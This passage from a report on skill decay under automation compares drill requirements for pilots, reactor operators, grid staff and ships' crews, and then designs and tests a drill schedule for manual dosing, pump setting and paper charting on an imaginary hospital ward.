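The 90-day quota does not guarantee practice without automation, because the rule does not restrict autopilot use or specify who must handle the controls. The equivalent rule for commuter and charter operators, eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, counts only take-offs and landings that the captain made as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". Neither quota covers navigation or working out what has failed, the skills on which the airline pilots in Casner's study did worst.

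Proficiency checks come closer to testing fallback skills because they include engine failures and missed approaches. A pilot who fails one cannot fly for the airline until they pass. But pilots other than captains can meet the rule with simulator training instead of a check, and an airline can replace the standard schedule with its own programme if the FAA approves it.

Reactor operators face stricter rules, set out in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*. Every operator must pass an operating test each year, and the NRC can order more training before someone who fails returns to work. Operators must also practise 12 listed tasks and faults every year, including controlling the feedwater manually during start-up and shutdown, and handling a loss of electrical power. They must practise another 15 every two years, including the failure of an automatic system that controls the reactor's power.

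Of these rules, this one comes closest to a drill schedule for fallback skills, but it has exceptions. Senior operators get credit for directing a task that someone else performs. Plants can also replace the list with a programme based on their own job analysis, if the NRC approves it. The rule does not require the yearly test to come before that year's training, so a good score may partly reflect recent relearning.

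NERC's grid standard, *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, requires yearly training for control-room operators on how to rebuild the system after a blackout, but it does not require any staff to pass a test. As proof of training, companies must have a copy of the material. They must also keep the dates and length of sessions for field staff whose restoration tasks fall outside their normal work, and for staff who start blackstart generators, which can start without power from the grid. Companies must take part in restoration drills when the regional coordinator asks, but the standard sets no interval for them.

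The same standard sets much stricter requirements for the machines. Companies must test each blackstart generator at least once every three calendar years and record how long it takes to start. The unit has to start without support from the grid or, if designed to do so, keep running when cut off from it. The staff who run the test will get some practice from it, but colleagues who were off that day may have had only the two-hour session.

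SOLAS requires more frequent practice than any of the US rules. Passenger ships must hold an abandon-ship drill and a fire drill every week, although not every crew member has to attend each one. Any ship must hold both drills within 24 hours of leaving port if more than a quarter of its crew did not take part in them aboard that ship in the previous month.

Ships' drills are also practical. Crews lower a lifeboat, run its engine and start a fire pump, and every three months the assigned crew has to manoeuvre each lifeboat in the water. But the convention sets no time limit or pass mark for individuals. The drill is recorded in the ship's log, and port inspectors who doubt a crew's competence can ask for a demonstration. Frequent practice also brings danger, because lifeboat drills have killed seafarers.

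### The longest gap that each rule allows

A rule can allow gaps between practices much longer than its stated interval, but the airline rule counts back 90 days from each flight. A pilot therefore can't go much longer than 90 days between a landing and the next flight without seeing a check pilot.

The reactor rule counts shifts by calendar quarter, so an operator could work five 12-hour shifts on the first five days of January and five more on the last five days of June, and still count as active throughout. That leaves 171 days without a shift, nearly twice the airline limit. Operators who miss the minimum must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant, before they return.

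Grid training can leave even longer gaps. If "annual" means once per calendar year, an operator can train at the start of January one year and at the end of December the next, almost 24 months apart. The gap between two-hour sessions could be nearly three years if every two consecutive calendar years must include one, or nearly four if companies count in fixed two-year blocks.

The people who drafted the current restoration standards tried to close this kind of loophole. They replaced "annual" with "at least once each 15 calendar months", then went back to "annual" after industry comments, according to a question NERC put to companies during the revision. A 15-month limit would have shortened the longest gap by eight or nine months wherever it applied.

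Little research supports gaps this long, since few retention studies waited more than a year and the average loss on hands-on tasks was already large before then. Working operators have far more experience than most of the people in those studies, so they may lose less. But a grid operator who has never had to restart a dead system has no real experience of that task, however many years they have spent in the control room.

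### Why regulators chose these intervals

The nuclear rule has the fullest explanation, which the NRC published in the Federal Register (1987), the US government's official journal. The NRC made the rule in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and a 1982 act of Congress that ordered it to regulate simulator training and the retesting of operators.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its draft schedule for testing reactor operators to a written examination at least every two years and an operating test every year, after many commenters asked for a more flexible cycle. It did not explain these intervals or give evidence about how fast operators forget. It openly chose the licence term for convenience, extending it from the five years in the draft to six because commenters wanted renewal to fit the medical examination that operators have every two years.

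The minimum number of shifts has a different purpose. The NRC wanted to keep people without current knowledge of the plant from running it, and was concerned about changes to the plant as well as fading skill. The draft covered operators who had been away from the work for four months or longer, and commenters found it unclear. The NRC did not explain how it arrived at seven shifts, or at 40 hours for those who return.

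The NRC also admitted that it lacked extensive data on how much a better licensing process improves human performance, which limited the accuracy of its cost and benefit estimates. Two commissioners disagreed with parts of the rule. One of them, James Asselstine, wanted every plant to have a simulator that matched its own control room, because he thought people learned far more from operating the controls than from memorising emergency procedures. Later experiments on refresher training are consistent with his view, since students who only rehearsed the steps of a plant start-up often could not carry them out.

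Under a 1987 rule, the NRC had to test every operator itself at least once in each six-year licence. Frederick Bernthal objected to this fixed interval. He wanted to relax it for plants that tested their staff well, so that examiners could concentrate on weaker plants. Today the NRC may run the tests itself or accept the plant's results. The agency is reviewing all its regulations, but its proposed overhaul of reactor rules, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would leave the operator-licensing rules unchanged.

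Convenience also appears to have shaped the grid intervals, at least in the change back from 15 months to "annual". FERC's *Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards* (2018) lists NERC's aims for the revision as streamlining the standards, focusing them more on results and answering an earlier FERC concern about restoration training. None of these aims explains why two hours every two years should be enough. A later FERC statement lists this version among the approved standards.

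The rule for airline landings does not include a reason for the 90-day interval. It is close to a quarter of a year, so it may be a convenient round figure, but this is a guess. Governments agreed the first version of SOLAS in 1914 in response to the sinking of the *Titanic*. The drill within 24 hours of sailing makes practical sense because sailors who know how to launch a lifeboat may not know that ship's lifeboats. This does not show that a month is the right interval between drills for a crew who have sailed together all year.

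None of these reasons comes from retention research. The regulators set their intervals without trials to support them. Trials did support the international draft recommendation on CPR training, but it named no interval. An employer can use the rules to see which schedules organisations have managed to keep up, but not as evidence that people will still have the skill when they need it.

### What the FAA advises about flying by hand

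In January 2013 the FAA sent airlines a safety alert called *Manual Flight Operations*. The agency had analysed flight data and found an increase in errors when pilots flew by hand, and it warned that constant use of the autopilot does not reinforce manual flying skills. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow and to cover manual flying in their policies and training. The FAA issued a second alert in 2017. Its broader 2022 guidance, *Flightpath Management*, also covers monitoring and the use of automated systems.

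These documents are advice, so airlines decide how much hand flying pilots do. The FAA has set no minimum number of approaches flown without the autopilot and no maximum time between them. Airlines also choose which phases of flight are suitable and whether to record the practice. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA for being poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

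The 2013 alert suggests using low-workload conditions for practice. This is sensible with passengers aboard, but it leaves out busy phases such as the missed approach, where Casner's pilots had more trouble. Pilots therefore also need harder exercises in a simulator.

Since March 2019, US airlines have had to give pilots some of that harder practice. The required simulator training includes recovering from a stall, flying slowly by hand and controlling the aircraft by hand after losing reliable airspeed readings. The airspeed exercise covers the failure that Casner's pilots handled worst, but it may help less with an unfamiliar fault, because pilots in training usually know which failure they are about to practise.

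### AI law and practice without the system

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it does not set how often people must practise working without them. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can detect malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

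An overseer who can no longer make a decision unaided will struggle to recognise when the system's decision is wrong. A regulator could therefore argue that competence includes regular unaided practice. However, neither article requires employers to test whether overseers can decide unaided, and a hospital could meet the training duty with a course on how the software works.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

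California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models covers developers' safety plans and incident reports, not the skills of people who use AI at work.

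## Writing a drill schedule and testing whether it works

Cyberattacks force hospitals back to paper often enough that a ward makes a good worked example. The imaginary ward used here has 30 nurses, and software with AI normally calculates drug doses, keeps the charts and controls the infusion pumps, which push drugs into a vein at a set rate. The ward's standards and starting intervals are also illustrative, and a real hospital's pharmacists and senior nurses would need to choose their own.

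### What staff struggled to do on paper

In May 2024, a ransomware attack cut off staff at Ascension, an American chain of 140 hospitals, from their electronic records. Marvin Ruckle, who had nursed newborns in intensive care for two decades, told reporters for KFF Health News' *Experts: US Hospitals Prone to Cyberattacks Like One That Hurt Patient Care at Ascension* that he nearly gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paperwork was confusing. Lisa Watson, another intensive care nurse, told them she nearly gave a critically ill patient the wrong drug because she could not scan it as usual. A doctor in Detroit told them that a patient had received a narcotic meant for someone else and ended up on a ventilator.

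Privacy laws prevented the reporters from checking these accounts against patient records. Ruckle and Watson belonged to a union that was pressing Ascension for more staff. Three weeks into the outage, both said they knew of no patient it had harmed, according to KCUR's *3 weeks into Ascension cyberattack, Kansas nurses raise patient safety concerns* (2024). In both near misses, the nurses had trouble matching the patient, the drug and the dose. Neither involved a wrong sum, so a drill that covered only arithmetic would not have helped them.

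In *A review of prescribing & administration errors*, Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019) counted mistakes more systematically at a London teaching hospital, where an unplanned outage had moved intensive care prescribing onto paper. They compared 47 patients' paper drug charts with the electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy. Pharmacists had double-checked the paper charts, though not consistently. This method treats the electronic prescription as correct, so it finds copying mistakes but not doses that were wrong before the outage.

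Straw, Kumar and colleagues reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and 184 Reddit posts in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (2026). They note that intensive care staff often rely on computers to calculate doses and gradually adjust them, which raises the risk of mistakes during an outage. Some cancer doctors who lost their chemotherapy software had to reconstruct doses from memory. If staff missed an allergy at admission, nobody on the ward was likely to notice it later.

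Better manual skills would prevent only some of the harm from a cyberattack. Straw and colleagues cite an American study that found a 34% to 38% rise in deaths among hospital patients during cyberattacks, but late laboratory results and missing scans could explain much of that rise. Practice also can't restore a lost allergy record. The ward should start with a printed list of each patient's drugs, doses and allergies, reprinted every shift, which would probably help more than extra drills.

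Staff seem to cope better with an outage when they still use paper or did so recently. After a cyberattack in February 2024, Romanian officials disconnected more than 100 hospitals from the internet. Some doctors said it helped that the country had digitised recently and staff still remembered the manual methods, according to Business Today's *No screens, no systems*. Most of the hospitals were back online within five days, so staff relied on those methods only briefly. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), PwC's review for Ireland's Health Service Executive, concluded that services still relying on paper were arguably the best equipped for a long outage. PwC took this as a sign of how much the service needed to modernise, and modernising will remove the advantage.

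### Naming the failure and the time it allows

A month-long outage calls for different preparation from one that lasts an afternoon. John Clark, a senior pharmacist at the University of Michigan health system, told KFF Health News that most hospital plans for long outages cover one to three days. Ascension took more than five weeks to restore its records, and Ireland's health service took about four months to recover nearly all its applications. Nichol Horvat, who nursed newborns at an Ascension hospital in Baltimore, told The Baltimore Banner that her training had covered outages lasting hours. Her unit spent four weeks faxing lists of the babies' drugs to the pharmacy, though she had never used a fax machine.

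Outages on this scale have continued. In April 2026, a hospital in Brockton, Massachusetts, expected to keep working from paper for two more weeks after a cyberattack (Hughes, 2026, *Cyberattack continues to disrupt operations at Signature Healthcare*). The imaginary ward plans for a similar failure, in which the dose software, charts and pump controls stop without warning at three in the morning and stay off for four weeks.

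The nurses then have very different amounts of time for each task. A patient whose blood pressure is falling may need a new pump rate within minutes, while the next routine dose may be an hour away. The nurses can take most of the night to set up paper charts for every patient, as long as someone first records which drugs are running.

Hospitals that have timed their fallback can offer a rough comparison. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that turned off its main system for about 90 minutes and used a backup prescribing program. Nurses took an average of 8 minutes to confirm a prescription, and staff took an average of almost 19 minutes to complete one. These averages come from only 22 prescriptions, written in the early hours after staff had plenty of notice, so a ward working on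 paper should expect to be slower.

### Setting the standard for each part

The ward splits the job into calculating doses by hand, setting the pumps manually and keeping paper charts with a printed guide. Each part needs its own standard, because a nurse can be good at one and poor at another.

The hardest routine calculation is the rate for a drug that a patient receives continuously. With the dose in micrograms per kilogram per minute, the weight in kilograms and the concentration in micrograms per millilitre, the rate in millilitres per hour is

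$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{dose} \times \text{weight} \times 60}{\text{concentration}}$$

For a 70 kg patient on a dose of 5, and a bag containing 1,600 micrograms per millilitre, this gives 5 × 70 × 60 / 1,600 = 13.1 millilitres an hour. Using the patient's weight in pounds gives 28.9, more than double the correct rate, and forgetting to multiply by 60 gives 0.2. Like the steps the artillery soldiers missed, these errors don't stop the nurse from carrying on, because the pump will accept any of the three numbers.

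To meet the standard for dose calculation, a nurse must answer five out of five questions correctly in ten minutes, with a calculator but no software or help. One question gives the weight in pounds, and another has two patients with the same surname. Five questions make it harder to pass by luck. A nurse who gets each question right 80% of the time passes about a third of the time, compared with about 90% for one who gets each right 98% of the time.

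For the pumps, a nurse must set the correct rate and volume by hand within three minutes and read them back to a colleague before starting. For charting, the nurse must transfer one patient's drugs, doses, times and allergies to paper within 15 minutes, using the guide, and leave nothing out.

The ward wants 90% of its nurses to meet each standard at any time. Even at that level, all five nurses on a night shift would meet a given standard on only about 59% of nights. The ward therefore also requires a second nurse to calculate every high-risk dose without seeing the first nurse's answer.

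### Choosing the first intervals

No trial has compared drill intervals for any of these tasks, so the starting intervals rely on evidence from other skills.

| Part of the job | Starting drill | Evidence for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose calculation | 10 minutes every month | Mental skills tend to fade faster than physical ones, and monthly CPR practice beat quarterly practice | CPR is a physical skill |
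| Manual pump setting | 15 minutes every three months | Quarterly CPR refreshers beat half-yearly ones, and obstetric skills dropped within three months | Pumps differ from both |
| Paper charting with a guide | 20 minutes every six months | Mechanics made few errors two months after training when they had manuals | Nobody tested them at six months |

Dose calculation gets the shortest interval because a wrong dose can kill and the nurse may have only minutes to work it out. Monthly drills also fit the finding that nurses' child CPR skills had begun to decline six weeks after a course. Nurses could work out real doses before looking at the software's answer, but the ward should lengthen the interval for this reason only if its own test results justify it.

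The quarterly interval for pumps is based on a study of emergency obstetric training in several countries, *Retention of knowledge and skills after Emergency Obstetric Care training*. Just after the course, skill scores were on average 59.8% higher than before it. Three months later they were 43.5% higher than before the course, so health workers had lost about a quarter of their gain. Scores at later tests, up to a year after the course, stayed between those two levels. Most of the measured loss had happened by three months, which is a reason to hold the first refresher earlier if the ward can manage it. Repeated testing may have raised the later scores.

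Paper charting can be drilled less often because staff have a guide and more time. The drill should include the pharmacy and the laboratory, since charts are useful only if those departments can act on them. In a twice-yearly drill, a nurse writes a paper order, someone carries it to the pharmacy, and a pharmacist fills it without phoning the ward. *When all computers shut down*, a study of a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital, recommends simulated computer shutdowns and a ready protocol for staff at all levels.

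### Comparing the staff time

The ward could instead send every nurse on one four-hour course a year.

| Schedule | Time per nurse each year | Time for 30 nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Dose calculation, 10 minutes monthly | 2 hours | 60 hours |
| Pump setting, 15 minutes quarterly | 1 hour | 30 hours |
| Paper charting, 20 minutes twice a year | 40 minutes | 20 hours |
| All three drills | 3 hours 40 minutes | 110 hours |
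| One four-hour course | 4 hours | 120 hours |

The drills take slightly less time than the course, and nurses go no more than a month without practising the most dangerous task. On the yearly schedule, a nurse might go eleven months without doing a calculation by hand.

Short sessions also lose time to handovers. Each nurse attends 18 drill sessions a year, and if handing over patients and returning to them takes five minutes each time, the ward loses another 45 hours. The schedule then takes more staff time than the course. The ward can reduce this loss by holding the drills at the bedside or in the drug room, and by adding the pump and charting drills to the monthly sessions, which cuts the number of sessions to 12.

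New nurses still need the full four-hour course before they join the drill schedule. If five start each year, that adds 20 hours a year. The ward should plan these hours separately, or managers may treat a ten-minute drill as a substitute for the course.

### Cold tests on every shift

The ward cannot wait for a real outage to find out whether the schedule works. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2017) found only 76 reports that explicitly described a safety event during a record-system outage, in a database of 80,381 patient safety reports. A single ward might go years without an outage, or have one and never record the mistakes made during it.

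Instead, the ward tests 20 randomly chosen nurses every quarter. Someone from outside the ward draws the names from the roster, including agency staff and people on nights and weekends, because an outage will affect whoever is on duty. The chosen nurse learns of the test only when it starts, and a colleague takes over the nurse's patients until it ends. If the ward is too busy, the tester notes the delay and comes back on another shift of the same kind, so that the sample doesn't gradually fill up with people from quiet shifts.

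Each test uses an imaginary patient, a paper order and a spare pump. The nurse answers the five dose questions, sets the pump to one of the rates and copies the order onto a paper chart. This takes about 20 minutes because the nurse charts only one order. Four rounds a year take about 27 hours of nurses' time and the same amount of testers' time.

The tester scores every step of the first attempt before giving any help. Nurses who fail then practise until they meet the standard, and come back a week later for another test. The ward keeps their first score on record, even if a later one is better. Testers need several versions of the questions, because nurses will tell their colleagues about the test.

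The timing of the tests also affects the results. People tested on random days will on average be only halfway through the gap between drills, and will score better than they would at the end of it. The ward therefore tests nurses in the two weeks before each quarterly drill, when the gap in pump practice is close to its longest. Charting is drilled every six months, so only every second round of tests comes at the end of its gap. By recording the days since each nurse's last practice, the ward can check whether skills decline within the gap.

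Nurses who have never used paper charts need a separate count. Suppose 14 of the 20 nurses have used them and 13 of those pass, while only two of the other six pass. The experienced nurses are doing well, and the four others who failed probably need the original course. Drilling everyone twice as often, as the overall result of 15 out of 20 might suggest, would waste the experienced nurses' time.

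### What 20 tests can tell the ward

If 17 of the 20 nurses pass, the pass rate is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. Even if only 70% of nurses could do the task, 17 or more of 20 would pass about one time in nine. With 85 passes out of 100 tests, the interval would narrow to about 76% to 91%, but this ward would need more than a year to run that many, and the nurses' skill could change in the meantime.

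The interval of 62% to 97% is calculated as if the 20 nurses were a sample from a very large group, which is reasonable for predicting how the ward's staff will do over the coming year. The ward can estimate more precisely how many of its current 30 nurses could pass today, because it has already tested two-thirds of them. Three failed, so at most 27 of the 30 could pass. A calculation for small groups gives a range of 22 to 27, or 73% to 90%. The ward could therefore still be far short of its 90% target or have reached it.

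### When to shorten or lengthen the interval

The ward needs a rule that does not overreact to one unlucky round. For each part of the job, it looks at the 20 first attempts and does the following:

- If 16 or fewer nurses pass, it halves the interval for that part.
- If 19 or 20 pass in two rounds in a row, it lengthens the interval by half, for example from three months to four and a half.
- Otherwise, it keeps the interval.

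The table shows how often this rule would change the interval for different shares of nurses who can really do the task. The figures are approximate because the calculation treats the 20 nurses as a sample from a large group.

| Share of nurses who can do the task | Chance of shortening after one round | Chance of lengthening after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 54% |
| 90% | 13% | 15% |
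| 80% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 89% | Less than 0.1% |

The rule shortens intervals faster than it lengthens them because wrongly lengthening one puts patients at risk, and the ward may not notice until the next outage. Unnecessarily halving the interval for dose calculation takes only about 60 extra hours a year. Nursing staff who retrained in CPR lost somewhat less skill after their second course than after their first, which supports lengthening intervals for people who keep passing, but only in small steps. No interval should exceed six months until the ward has had several good rounds at that length.

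Before halving an interval, the ward should check which steps people missed. If most failures come from using a weight in pounds, a box marked "kg" on the paper chart may fix the problem without taking any staff time. If nurses failed because the guide was missing from its drawer, more drills will not help. The rule applies to the ward as a whole, so a nurse who repeatedly fails needs an individual interval even if the others are doing well. A hospital that collects enough scores could use them to schedule each nurse's next drill, as the Air Force model does for CPR.

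### Attendance, warnings and confidence

Managers often count how many people attended training because attendance is easy to record, but this can make a department look well trained when it isn't. In *Impact of structured basic life-support course on nurses' cardiopulmonary resuscitation knowledge*, two-thirds of the nurses in a children's department had completed CPR training within the previous six months, but their knowledge and skills were very poor.

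Ascension said after its attack that its care teams were trained for such disruptions, but Ruckle said he had had no training for it. Both statements could be true if the training covered only short outages or reached only some staff. *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that doctors at the University of Mississippi Medical Center, where an attack closed all 35 clinics in February 2026, practise working without computers. The fact that they practise does not show how well they do it, so a ward that reports on its drill schedule should give both the share of nurses who attended drills and the share who passed a cold test.

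Announced drills also make staff look better prepared than they are, because staff can look up the procedure the night before and the hospital can put its most experienced people on shift. The hospital that timed its backup prescribing program told departments in advance, chose the quietest hours and could turn its normal system back on. Such a drill is still a safe way to find faults in the equipment, and the ward should hold one before any unannounced test.

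The ward should test nurses rather than take their word that they are ready, since soldiers' own estimates of how much retraining they needed were almost unrelated to their results. Testers can ask each nurse to predict the result before starting. Nurses who expect to pass and then fail are the most dangerous in an outage, because they are unlikely to ask a colleague to check their work. The ward can then tell staff how often confident predictions were wrong.

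### When the trainers have lost the skill

After enough years of automation, the people who teach fallback skills may need training themselves. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a survey of a trauma centre hit by ransomware, which found that trainee surgeons who were competent with digital systems had trouble adapting to manual ones. Senior surgeons had to make an extra effort to teach them, and could do so because they still knew how to use manual systems, but these surgeons will eventually retire.

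Experience alone is also a poor qualification for teaching. In the child CPR study that found a decline at six weeks, working nurses did better than student nurses on knowledge, but the students did better on practical skills. The researchers suspected that the working nurses might have learned incorrect technique earlier in their careers. On the imaginary ward, trainers must pass the cold test, scored by a pharmacist from another department, before they teach. The nurses who remember paper best also check the printed guide while they still work there.

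### When the fallback itself has changed

Watson had used paper charts for about half her career, so she had a skill that many of her younger colleagues lacked. She told KFF Health News that working on paper after the attack was nothing like before, because the old systems for getting orders to other departments were gone. Nurses in Kansas told KCUR that they no longer had enough carbon-copy forms and fax machines. A drill in the old paper routine would not have prepared them, because it relied on systems and equipment that were gone or in short supply.

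The same problem arose in space in 1997, with a highly trained operator. Russian Progress cargo ships normally docked with the Mir space station automatically, using radar. As a backup, a cosmonaut on the station could steer the ship remotely with hand controllers and a television picture from the ship. On 25 June the commander, Vasili Tsibliyev, was testing this method when the ship hit the station and punctured its hull. The crew sealed off the damaged module about 11 minutes later.

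In *Collision in Space*, the NASA researcher Stephen Ellis reports that Tsibliyev had last trained on a docking simulator four months before the collision, just before his launch, because Mir had no simulator aboard. His colleagues considered him one of the best operators of the docking system. His only attempt to use it since that training had been on 4 March, when the television picture failed and another cargo ship missed the station by an estimated 30 to 200 metres.

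Mission controllers had also changed the task. They switched off the radar because it might have interfered with the picture, so Tsibliyev had to judge the ship's distance and speed from the size of the station on a screen, with moving clouds behind it. The approach also aimed at a point about a kilometre behind the station, whereas earlier ones had aimed almost directly at it. When he took control, the ship was closing at an estimated 6.5 metres a second instead of the planned 5. Ellis concludes that Tsibliyev may not have had enough recent practice for those particular conditions.

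The four-month gap does not fully explain the collision. Tsibliyev had two days of rest in four months, was sleeping badly and stood to lose pay if he did not complete planned tasks. After the accident, some other cosmonauts who tried a similar approach in a simulator also missed the target or hit the station, although many of those simulations probably made the ship harder to control than the real one had been. Ellis does not try to rank the causes. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* emphasizes understanding a new system and how it can fail before relying on it. A refresher on the usual approach the week before might not have prevented the collision.

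The ward therefore drills whenever the fallback changes, even if no drill is scheduled. Such changes include a new pump model, an update that moves the manual controls to another menu, a redesigned chart or a pharmacy that has given up its fax machine. Before the change takes effect, one nurse from each shift tries the whole procedure with the current guide, and the ward corrects whatever goes wrong. *Electronic health record downtime responses* describes an American health system that reviews its plan for record-system outages every year and runs exercises that cover each part of it. The ward does the same, since small changes can build up unreported.
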